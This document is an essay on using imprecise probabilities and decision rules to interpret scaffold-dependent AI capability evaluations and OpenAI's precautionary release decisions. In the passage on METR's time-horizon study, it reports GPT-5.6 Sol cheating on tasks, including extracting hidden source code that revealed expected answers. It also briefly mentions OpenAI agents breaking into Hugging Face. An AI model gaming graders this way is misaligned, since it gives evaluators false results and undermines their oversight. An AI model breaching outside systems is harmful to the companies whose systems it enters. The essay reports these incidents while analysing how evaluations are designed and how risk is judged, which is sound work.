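This dispute is mostly about private belief. Publishing a report doesn't involve betting, and a reader with a precise probability can apply it to the published scores. A version of the problem could still arise inside an organisation. Suppose one department of a regulator is deciding whether to adopt a measure that helps if the model exceeds the threshold, and another is considering a measure that helps if it doesn't. If the payoffs are like Elga's and both departments interpret the same wide bounds cautiously, each may decline its own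 measure, although adopting both would be sure to help. They could avoid this by deciding together, without assigning weights to the scaffolds.

### When learning widens the bounds

Another objection is that new information can make imprecise probabilities less precise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White drew wide attention to it with a puzzle about a painted coin, and an evaluation log can have the same structure as that puzzle.

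Suppose the log records one attempt at one task, and a fair coin toss decided whether the attempt used an old or a new scaffold. The model can solve this task with exactly one of them, and the reader has no idea which. Before looking at the result, the reader should assign a probability of one half to the attempt having used the new scaffold.

The reader then learns that the attempt succeeded. If $q$ is the probability that the new scaffold is the one that works, then

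$$P(\text{new} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}q}{\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)} = q.$$

But the reader knows nothing about $q$, so the probability that the attempt used the new scaffold could now be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the attempt had failed, the probability would have been $1-q$, which could also be anywhere from 0 to 1. Whatever the result, the reader goes from a precise probability to complete ignorance.

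White thinks this counts against imprecise probabilities because the result seems irrelevant to how the coin landed, and if the reader knows they will end up with bounds of 0 to 1 either way, it's hard to see why they should start at one half. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the result is irrelevant only if $q$ is exactly one half, and the reader had no evidence for that. People with different precise values of $q$ would also disagree after seeing the result, and the wide bounds represent that disagreement. Success and failure also leave the reader in different states, because the probability is $q$ in one case and $1-q$ in the other, but the bounds alone don't show this.

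In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether a different updating rule, or limits on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, could avoid or reduce the problem of dilation. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so the problem isn't limited to imprecise probabilities.

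Dilation matters for public reports because publishing more information could make some of the bounds wider. Publishing the underlying scores can narrow them a lot. In the invented example, suppose the coin toss was between A and C, and the task was drawn at random from those the model solves with exactly one of the two. Since the model solves 84 tasks with A and 132 with C, it must solve between 16 and 84 with both. If the overlap is 16, it solves 116 tasks only with C and 68 only with A. If the overlap is 84, it solves 48 only with C and none only with A. After a success, the probability that the attempt used C is therefore between 116/184, or 63%, and 100%. Task-by-task results would reduce this range to a single number.

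Complete ignorance also makes learning impossible in some cases. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether most deployments use C, and receives evidence that is twice as likely if they do, which doubles the odds. A probability between 10% and 90% rises to between 18% and 95%, and after ten independent pieces of evidence like this it is above 99%. But a probability between 0% and 100% stays there however much evidence arrives, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero.

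Walley answers that complete ignorance is a trivial starting point, and that people who start close to it can still learn. The problem is also less serious for usage surveys, since a regulator who counts deployments directly doesn't need to update a prior probability.

### A distribution over the weights

A Bayesian doesn't have to choose equal weights. The evaluator could instead treat every possible set of usage shares for A, B and C as equally likely and calculate a distribution for the average score in use. Ignoring sampling error, this distribution has a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the probability that the average exceeds 60% is

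$$\frac{(66-60)^2}{(66-42)(66-55)} = 0.14.$$

This is a serious alternative to bounds. It doesn't assume that anyone knows the shares, and it gives the reader more information than the range does. It also resembles Carr's proposal to represent poor evidence as uncertainty about which probabilities to have.

However, the result still depends on how the evaluator counts scaffolds. If the evaluator adds the two near-copies of C and treats every division of weight among the five scaffolds as equally likely, the mean rises to 59.0% and the probability that the average exceeds 60% rises from 14% to 45%, even though the evaluator has learned nothing about usage. A distribution over weights can therefore express ignorance only relative to a particular list of scaffolds.

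The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a decision uses only the average of such a distribution, the extra layer makes no difference and the result is an ordinary precise probability. In a public report, the evaluator should therefore publish the distribution itself and show how it changes under at least one other reasonable starting assumption. Readers who reject both assumptions can still use the range if it appears next to the distribution.

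Precise probabilities are easier to score than imprecise ones, which is a clear advantage in public. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest belief. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report always has a better expected score than any other report. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an earlier theorem to show that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities.

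This matters if a regulator wants to reward good forecasts, since a forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong but tells the regulator nothing. It applies to the 42% to 66% range if the evaluator presents the range as a prediction of future scores, but not if the range is only a record of test results.

### When refusing is less honest

The argument for bounds depends on the lack of evidence about use. If a developer has usage records and publishes only the range, it is hiding relevant evidence. Suppose that in the invented example its records show that 90% of the work goes through C. Even if all the rest goes through A, the average score in use is at least

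$$0.9 \times 66 + 0.1 \times 42 = 63.6.$$

Ignoring sampling error, this figure is above the 60% threshold. The range from 42% to 66% is inconclusive because it includes values above and below the threshold. A developer that can't publish its records for commercial reasons could still say that C's share is at least 90%.

An evaluator can also widen a range on purpose by adding scaffolds that nobody would use. Suppose three ordinary scaffolds score 63%, 66% and 70%, all above the threshold. If the evaluator adds a fourth that stops after two steps and scores 20%, the range becomes 20% to 70%, and the evaluator can claim the results are inconclusive. Choosing the scaffolds before seeing any scores and publishing each score separately would protect readers better.

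The philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities support neither tactic. Joyce's set contains the probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. If records rule out some usage shares, or if it is obvious that nobody would run a given scaffold, the bounds should reflect that.

Evaluators can also assign weights honestly without much evidence, as long as they disclose how little they have. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend that evaluators rate the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. They also suggest intervals for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, such as a 25% to 50% chance of inaccurate output instead of a 40% chance. Current practice is far from this, since 75% of results in the fairness evaluations of hiring systems they reviewed had no estimate of variability.

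In the invented example, an evaluator could honestly report an average of 54.3% with the note "equal weights, no usage data, weak support", though a reader may not find the figure very useful. The honesty argument therefore applies mainly to weights that readers can't see or that seem better supported than they are.

### Results that need separate labels

Sometimes neither weights nor a single interval is appropriate, because the scores from different configurations measure different things. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

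With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, ran Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
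|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, so the 37-point gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. At equal effort, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. The two best scores average 81.3%, which is far from every score in the table. A single interval over all twelve runs would go from 17.5% to 99.9% and would not show that every Provider Adapter score is at least 34 points higher than every Standard score.

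ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with its own provider's features. The Standard score of 62.7% is therefore relevant to someone comparing Astra with other companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter scores are relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's features. Both choices are correct for their purposes, so usage shares give no reason to prefer one over the other.

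Leaving out the labels has already caused confusion. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake in its coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92.

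In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already given reason to expect a harness effect for Sol too. It described how retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised Sol's results. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result on its leaderboard and label each.

The difference can also come from the scoring rule. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends enormously on what the evaluator does with such attempts:

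- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If they are left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure measures how well Sol did within the rules, but may understate its ability, since Sol might have been able to solve those tasks properly. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which is doubtful. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often Sol could satisfy the scoring program, whether or not it did the work.

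Averaging these estimates would make little sense, because the scoring rules define three different quantities. Even if the last estimate were exactly 270 hours, the ordinary average would be 117 hours, while the geometric mean, often used for quantities that vary by large factors, would be 60 hours. An interval from 11.3 to more than 270 hours would also be misleading, because it would look like uncertainty about a single quantity.

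Labeling the estimates doesn't make them reliable, either. METR considers none of them robust and says 270 hours is well beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. It also believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so changing either might change all three figures. To judge whether Sol was far ahead of other models, METR relied instead on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

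## When bounds are too wide to decide

Suppose that, in the invented example, a developer must use the test report to decide whether to add a safeguard, such as extra monitoring, before releasing the model. Without the safeguard, the developer loses 100 if the true success rate exceeds the policy threshold, and nothing otherwise. The safeguard costs 20 and fully prevents the loss. The true success rate here is the rate with the scaffold customers will use, and the developer doesn't know whether that is A, B or C.

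If $p$ is the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold, releasing without the safeguard has an expected loss of $100p$. The two options are equally good when $100p = 20$, so the break-even probability is 0.2. In general, this probability is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents.

The developer only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below 0.2. The table applies this test to the same scores at five possible thresholds, again using the normal approximation.

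| Threshold (invented data) | Probability of exceeding it with A | With B | With C | Expected loss without the safeguard | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98 to 100 | Safeguard |
| 44% | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 28 to 100 | Safeguard |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0 to 96 | Depends on the scaffold |
| 68% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0 to 28 | Depends on the scaffold |
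| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.4 | No safeguard |

The range of scores is 24 points wide in every row, but the best option is clear in three of the five. The width of the bounds on the probability isn't a reliable guide either. At a threshold of 44%, those bounds are 0.72 wide, yet the safeguard is clearly better. At 68%, they are only 0.28 wide, but they include 0.2, so the best option is unclear.

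Better information can therefore narrow the bounds a lot without settling the decision. Suppose the loss depends on a single deployment picked at random from the incomplete usage survey described earlier, in which at least half of deployments use B and at most a fifth use C. The probability of exceeding 60% is then between 0.04 and 0.25. This range is less than a quarter as wide as the original, but the developer still can't tell which option is better.

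Very wide intervals can also be useful. Gringras's 95% interval for the reliability of a composite safety score runs from 0.000 to 0.879, which is nearly as wide as it could be. But someone who would use the composite only if its reliability were at least 0.9 can decide against it, because the whole interval is below 0.9.

At the 60% threshold, the decision depends mainly on how likely customers are to use scaffold C. If that chance is above 21%, the safeguard is better, regardless of how the remaining chance is split between A and B. If it is below about 14%, releasing without the safeguard is better. Between those figures, the answer also depends on how likely B is. A developer who is confident that the chance of C falls outside that range can decide without choosing exact weights.

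The decision is also easier if the developer worries about an attacker who can pick the scaffold. The attacker would choose C or a better one, so the probability of exceeding 60% is about 0.96 or more, and the safeguard is worth its cost.

### Rules that can leave both options open

If the developer can't answer the question about C, the choice depends on a decision rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for making decisions with a credal set instead of a single distribution. Below, $E_P(d)$ is the expected loss of option $d$ under $P$, where $P$ can be any distribution in the credal set.

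Interval dominance discards an option if its lowest expected loss is higher than the highest expected loss of some other option $e$:

$$\min_P E_P(d) > \max_P E_P(e).$$

At the 60% threshold, the expected loss is between 0 and 96 without the safeguard and exactly 20 with it. Since 20 falls within that range, the bounds don't rule out either option.

Maximality, which Walley proposed, compares the options under one distribution at a time. It discards $d$ if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution:

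$$E_P(d) > E_P(e) \quad \text{for all } P.$$

Leaving out the safeguard changes the expected loss by between −20 and +76, depending on the scaffold. Neither option is worse for every scaffold, so both remain under consideration.

E-admissibility, which Levi advocated, keeps an option only if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution. Release without the safeguard is best under the distributions for A and B, and the safeguard is best under the one for C, so this rule also keeps both options.

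With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Interval dominance gives the same answer here because the safeguard's expected loss is 20 under every distribution. It can give a different answer if the expected losses of both options are uncertain. Suppose the developer could release the model through a slower process that also has no safeguard and adds 1 to the loss whatever happens. Its expected loss would be between 1 and 97, which overlaps the range of 0 to 96 for the faster release, so interval dominance would keep it. Maximality would discard it because it is always worse by 1.

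A third option shows how maximality and E-admissibility differ. Suppose the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, which costs 15 in lost sales and a further 30 if the rate exceeds the threshold. The expected loss is $15 + 30p$. This is better than the safeguard at low values of $p$ and better than full release without one at high values, so maximality keeps the limited release. But E-admissibility discards it because it is not the best of the three at any value of $p$. Even at the break-even probability, its expected loss is 21, while the expected loss of each of the others is 20.

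Troffaes considers this an advantage of E-admissibility, because a random choice between the other options can beat an option that is never the best. Choosing full release with a 28% chance and the safeguard otherwise gives an expected loss of $14.4 + 28p$, which is lower than the never-best option's $15 + 30p$ for every $p$. In Troffaes's example, a person chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance leaves five bets, maximality four and E-admissibility three.

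These rules never keep more options when the credal set shrinks, so better evidence can only help the developer choose. The developer can use the safeguard temporarily while finding out which scaffold customers will run. Compared with using the safeguard permanently, this information saves 20 if the scaffold is A, about 12 if it is B and nothing if it is C, so it is worth at most 20.

### Rules that force a choice

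The worst-case rule, which Troffaes calls Γ-maximin, selects the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. In the 60% case, that loss is 96 without the safeguard and 20 with it, so the developer should use the safeguard.

The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but it would have favoured the safeguard even before testing, when $p$ could have been anywhere from 0 to 1. The 600 attempts with the three scaffolds therefore made no difference to the decision. Troffaes points out that the rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance.

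Under the worst-case rule, learning something can also leave a person worse off. Troffaes cites Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against the rule, which is about sequences of decisions. Such a problem can arise with the evaluation log from the discussion of dilation, where learning the result widened the reader's probability for the new scaffold from one half to anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reader can either pay 20 or take a risk that loses 30 if the attempt used the new scaffold. Before seeing the result, the risk has an expected loss of 15, so the reader should take it. After seeing either result, the worst-case loss is 30, so the reader should pay 20. A reader who foresees this would pay up to 5 not to see the result.

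Hurwicz's rule is less extreme because it combines the worst and best cases. For each option, the decision-maker calculates

$$\alpha \max_P E_P(d) + (1-\alpha)\min_P E_P(d)$$

and selects the option with the lowest result. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls $\alpha$ the pessimism index. It runs from 0, which considers only the best case, to 1, which is the worst-case rule. In the 60% case, the result is $96\alpha$ without the safeguard and 20 with it. The developer should therefore use the safeguard if $\alpha$ is above 0.21.

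That is the same figure as for the chance that customers use C if A is the only alternative. The two match because C gives the worst case for release without the safeguard and A gives the best, so a weight of $\alpha$ on the worst case has the same effect on this decision as a weight of $\alpha$ on C and the rest on A. An analyst who sets $\alpha$ at one half because it seems neutral is treating $p$ as 0.48, the midpoint of the bounds, although nothing in the probability box favours that value. Hurwicz's rule therefore requires the kind of judgement that the evaluator avoided by publishing bounds.

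However, $\alpha$ reflects a general caution rather than a belief about scaffolds. This caution puts more weight on whatever is bad for the person deciding. Suppose that a customer loses 100 if the rate is 60% or lower, and both the customer and the developer set $\alpha$ at 0.7. The developer then acts as if the probability of exceeding 60% were 0.67 and the customer acts as if it were 0.29, so no single belief would explain both figures.

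This can be a reasonable attitude, and unlike with equal weights, adding near-copies of C would not change the result. But the evidence can't determine how cautious someone should be. If an evaluator sets $\alpha$ and publishes only the recommendation, readers who would have chosen a different value can't tell whether they should disagree.

The choice of rule matters even more when there are several options. Denœux compares five stocks under three economic scenarios, with no information about how likely the scenarios are. One stock is never better than a certain other stock and sometimes worse, so an investor can discard it. Each of the remaining four comes first under at least one rule:

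- The first stock has the best worst case.
- The second has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario.
- The third has the best possible payoff.
- The fourth has the highest average, and also wins under Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha$ at one half.

Denœux finds this disagreement disturbing. It means an investor could justify buying any of the four by choosing the rule after seeing the payoffs. A developer could do the same after seeing test results, so a policy that relies on a decision rule should specify the rule before anyone runs the tests.

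### Untested scaffolds and unequal stakes

A common objection to worst-case rules is that every untested scaffold becomes a reason for caution. At the 75% threshold, the scores for A, B and C show that the developer doesn't need the safeguard. But if customers might use an untested fourth scaffold, and the developer assumes nothing about it, $p$ could be as high as 1. The worst-case loss is then 100, so the safeguard is the better choice under the rule.

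Testing the fourth scaffold wouldn't help, because there could always be a fifth. A developer who follows the rule strictly would use every safeguard that costs less than the loss it might prevent, however low the threshold for concern or poor the scores. The tests would not influence the decision, which is a serious problem for a policy that is supposed to depend on them.

The usual reply is that one kind of error can be much worse than the other. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on the worst-case rule. In the invented example, a fourth scaffold justifies the safeguard only if the chance that customers will use it and exceed 75% is about 0.2 or more. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, a chance of 0.002 would be enough. The developer still has to judge the chance, but only whether it is above or below the threshold.

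With stakes of 100 and 20, a developer could reasonably release the model without the safeguard. If all four scaffolds are exchangeable, the fourth has a one-in-four chance of scoring above 66% and a lower chance of scoring above 75%. With stakes of 10,000 and 20, a developer with the same scores has a much better reason to be cautious, because it would be hard to be confident that the chance of scoring above 75% is below 0.002.

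The argument from unequal stakes can also make the break-even probability look lower than it is. The invented example assumes that exceeding the threshold always causes the loss and that the safeguard always prevents it. In practice, a model may have a dangerous capability that nobody uses, and safeguards can fail. If $h$ is the chance that harm follows when an unprotected model has the capability, and $e$ is the share of that risk the safeguard removes, then the break-even probability for a safeguard costing $c$ and a loss of $L$ is

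$$p^* = \frac{c}{h\,e\,L}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm would amount to $200 billion and a safeguard costs $1 billion. Dividing the cost by the harm suggests that the safeguard is worthwhile if the model has more than a 0.5% chance of having the capability. But if $h$ is 10% and $e$ is 50%, the required chance is 10%. If $h$ is 1% and $e$ is still 50%, the safeguard only breaks even if the model certainly has the capability. Much of the disagreement about precaution may therefore be about $h$ and $e$, and better capability scores would not resolve it.

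Safeguards can also cause harm. If monitoring prevented defenders from finding a software flaw in time, the loss from monitoring, normally 20, might be 120. The worst-case rule would then favour release without monitoring, which has a worst-case loss of 96. Whether the rule leads to caution depends on which losses the analyst includes.

### How OpenAI acts on inconclusive evidence

OpenAI has made several decisions of this kind. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework covers only harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

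Under the framework, testers try to find out how much an attacker could get from a model by using its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI still regards any one attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds keep improving. A group of company leaders then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not, or needs more research. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, work on safeguards starts before that decision.

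In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said they couldn't be sure the model had this ability, but releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The argument is that wrongly omitting safeguards would be worse than adding unnecessary ones. OpenAI later gave the same reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example of the precaution that new technologies require.

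OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows what the company means when it "cannot rule out" High capability in cybersecurity. It describes three tests: professional hacking competitions, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI treated it as High while acknowledging that it might not be.

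Here, "cannot rule out" meant that the model had passed every test in a demanding set, which is much stronger evidence than the existence of an untested scaffold. Taken literally, the phrase could apply to almost any model, but OpenAI was not applying a strict worst-case rule, since its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High.

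But the evidence that separated those two models may have been thin. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough to count as High, and it uses the web-application test to measure consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of one challenge out of 34. Other results, including those from the simulated network, may also have influenced the decision.

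This use of the tests is also in tension with the framework's treatment of scores as lower bounds, because a lower bound can't show that a model lacks a capability. Treating GPT-5.2-Codex as below High therefore required assuming that OpenAI's scaffolds were close enough to the best an attacker could build.

One part of OpenAI's method does resemble an upper bound. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. On a test of practical biology knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time. Counting those answers as failures would give a score 30 percentage points lower than counting them as successes. OpenAI uses the higher figure so that refusals don't lead it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

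The precaution was less consistent when a safeguard depended on two uncertain capabilities. Safety experts claimed that the High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex also required protections against the model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. OpenAI thus acted on a possible cybersecurity capability but required autonomy to be demonstrated first. The framework's wording leaves room for this interpretation, but applying different standards to the two uncertainties isn't consistently precautionary.

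### Astra and the price of precaution

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with Critical capability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the announcement on preliminary tests and expert opinion.

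OpenAI acted before reaching a firm conclusion. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored every use in which the model could take actions, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. The framework's guideline for a Critical model was stricter and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. This middle course left time to gather more evidence.

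That evidence arrived within four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

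Whether the August decision was right depends on what OpenAI knew on 7 August and what the precautions cost, not on the later finding. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist, just as a safeguard can be worth 20 when there is a 30% chance of losing 100. OpenAI's announcements about Astra give neither a probability of Critical capability nor an estimate of the losses, so outsiders can't check whether the break-even test favoured the precautions. OpenAI didn't present the decision as an application of imprecise probability, and someone with a single probability of 10% and a break-even figure of 1% would also have acted.

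OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, which it attributes partly to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra played no part in the break-in. After Astra's release, OpenAI expected its safety checks to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems.

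OpenAI is changing how it handles such cases. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, the company also requires stronger evidence that models behave as intended.

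This changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the 2025 framework, a model that stayed below the indicative thresholds on its tests could go ahead without further safeguards. If OpenAI applies the new reviews strictly, a model will stay at its current stage until enough evidence shows it is safe to move on. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

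## Narrowing the bounds with stated assumptions

A developer who holds a model back until the evidence improves needs to know which evidence could change the decision. In the invented example, the chance that the true success rate exceeds 60% is between 0 and 0.96, and the developer should add the safeguard if that chance is above the break-even probability of 0.2. Evidence about which scaffold customers run would narrow these bounds. Assumptions would also narrow them, but the narrower bounds would be only as reliable as the assumptions.

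Economists call this kind of analysis partial identification, because it narrows the possible values of a quantity but may leave more than one. Charles Manski, who began the systematic study of the subject, explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the analyst first works out what the data show under weak and highly credible assumptions, then what stronger assumptions would add. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions get stronger. In the approach described in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, analysts start with the data alone and report how each assumption changes the answer. The process may end in a single number, but that isn't the goal in itself.

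### What each assumption buys

If $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ are the chances that a customer runs each scaffold, the chance that the customer's true success rate exceeds 60% is

$$p = 0 \times w_A + 0.08\,w_B + 0.96\,w_C.$$

An assumption about how the system is used rules out some sets of weights. The bounds are then the lowest and highest values of $p$ that the remaining weights allow.

| Assumption (invented data) | Chance of exceeding 60% | Decision at a break-even probability of 0.2 | Evidence that would justify it |
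|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use A, B or C | 0 to 0.96 | Open | A list of the scaffolds that work with the model |
| Nobody uses A | 0.08 to 0.96 | Open | Proof that the developer has withdrawn A |
| At least half of deployments use C | 0.48 to 0.96 | Safeguard | Usage records or a random sample |
| Everybody uses B | 0.08 | No safeguard | A contract, and a technical block on other scaffolds |

The lower bound of 0.48 comes from putting half the weight on C and half on A. Even the first row depends on an assumption, because an untested scaffold could raise the upper bound to 1.

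Excluding A does not settle the decision, but it lowers the share of C that would justify the safeguard from 21% to 14%.

The assumption that at least half of deployments use C is therefore stronger than necessary. If the developer contacts 100 randomly chosen deployments, about 60 would have to confirm that they use C to support "at least half" with 95% confidence, which gives a lower limit of 52%. Only 30 confirmations would be needed to support "at least 21%". Both limits hold even if none of the other deployments reply. The developer should rely on the weaker claim, since it leads to the same decision and is easier to defend.

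Fixing deployment to B has the opposite effect and makes the safeguard unnecessary. A plan to sell the model with B isn't enough evidence that deployment is fixed if customers can also connect the model to their own software. The last two rows of the table contradict each other, so they are alternatives, not successive steps. A developer could reach either decision by picking one of these rows, and only the evidence can show which row is right.

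Readers with different stakes need different assumptions. At a break-even probability of 0.05, excluding A is enough to justify the safeguard. At 0.6, the decision is still open even assuming that at least half of deployments use C. Readers can't make these comparisons if an evaluator publishes only one number. Two evaluators might also publish 42% and 66% for the same model because each assumed a different scaffold without saying so. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes".

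### Assumptions about missing answers

The survey of deployments is incomplete. The companies that never replied account for 20% of deployments and might use C, so the chance of exceeding 60% could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.25, which leaves the decision open.

Researchers often assume that missing answers are missing at random, meaning that whether someone answers doesn't depend on what the answer would be. Among the deployments in the survey with at least a partial answer, five eighths use B, the rest are known only to use A or B, and none use C. If the companies that didn't answer are like the others, nobody uses C, the chance of exceeding 60% is between 0.05 and 0.08, and the safeguard isn't worth its cost.

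This assumption alone would settle the decision, but it is a weak basis for one. Companies that gain an advantage from C may be the least willing to say what they run. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. A few more replies would be a much better basis. If companies with a third of the silent deployments answered and none of them used C, C's share could be at most 13.3%. The upper bound would then be 0.196, just below the break-even probability, with no assumption about the companies still silent.

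Old records raise a similar problem. Suppose C had 40% of deployments last year. If its share is the same this year, the chance of exceeding 60% is at least 0.39, but there is no good reason to expect exactly the same share. Manski and Pepper proposed replacing equalities like this with limits on how much a quantity can change, an approach that *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) calls bounded variation. If C's share fell by at most 10 points, the chance is at least 0.29. The safeguard remains the better choice for any fall of up to 19 points. Readers can judge whether a larger fall is plausible more easily than whether last year's records are "approximately" right.

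Several limits of this kind can be combined, but if they are too tight, there may be no value that satisfies all of them. In that case, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

Critics of bounds from weak assumptions mainly complain that they are too wide. In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested treating surveys cautiously by assuming nothing about the missing answers. Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski answers that researchers should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Both views have some merit in the survey example. The bounds don't settle the decision, but they show that it depends on what the silent companies run, which the developer can find out.

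### What more tasks change

Running more tasks would not narrow the bounds. If the model attempted 800 tasks with each scaffold and succeeded at the same rates, each standard error would halve. The 60% threshold would then be 2.8 standard errors above B's score and 3.6 below C's, instead of 1.4 and 1.8.

| Assumption (invented data) | 200 tasks per scaffold | 800 tasks per scaffold |
|---|---|---|
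| Customers use A, B or C | 0 to 0.96 | 0.000 to 1.000 |
| Nobody uses A | 0.08 to 0.96 | 0.002 to 1.000 |
| At least half of deployments use C | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Everybody uses B | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The bounds in the first row widen slightly, as the probability box did, because each scaffold's result is now clearer. Econometricians distinguish this kind of problem from sampling error. In 1949, Tjalling Koopmans defined an identification problem by asking what would remain unknown if the analyst knew the exact distribution of the observations. Here, the analyst would still not know which scaffold customers run. The ceiling on the reliability of model rankings is also an identification problem.

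The extra 600 tasks per scaffold are still useful once someone knows which scaffold is in use. If it is B, the chance of exceeding the threshold falls from 0.08 to 0.002. With 800 tasks per scaffold, the developer also hardly needs to ask how the other deployments divide between A and B, because the safeguard is better if C's share is above 20% and worse if it is below 19.8%.

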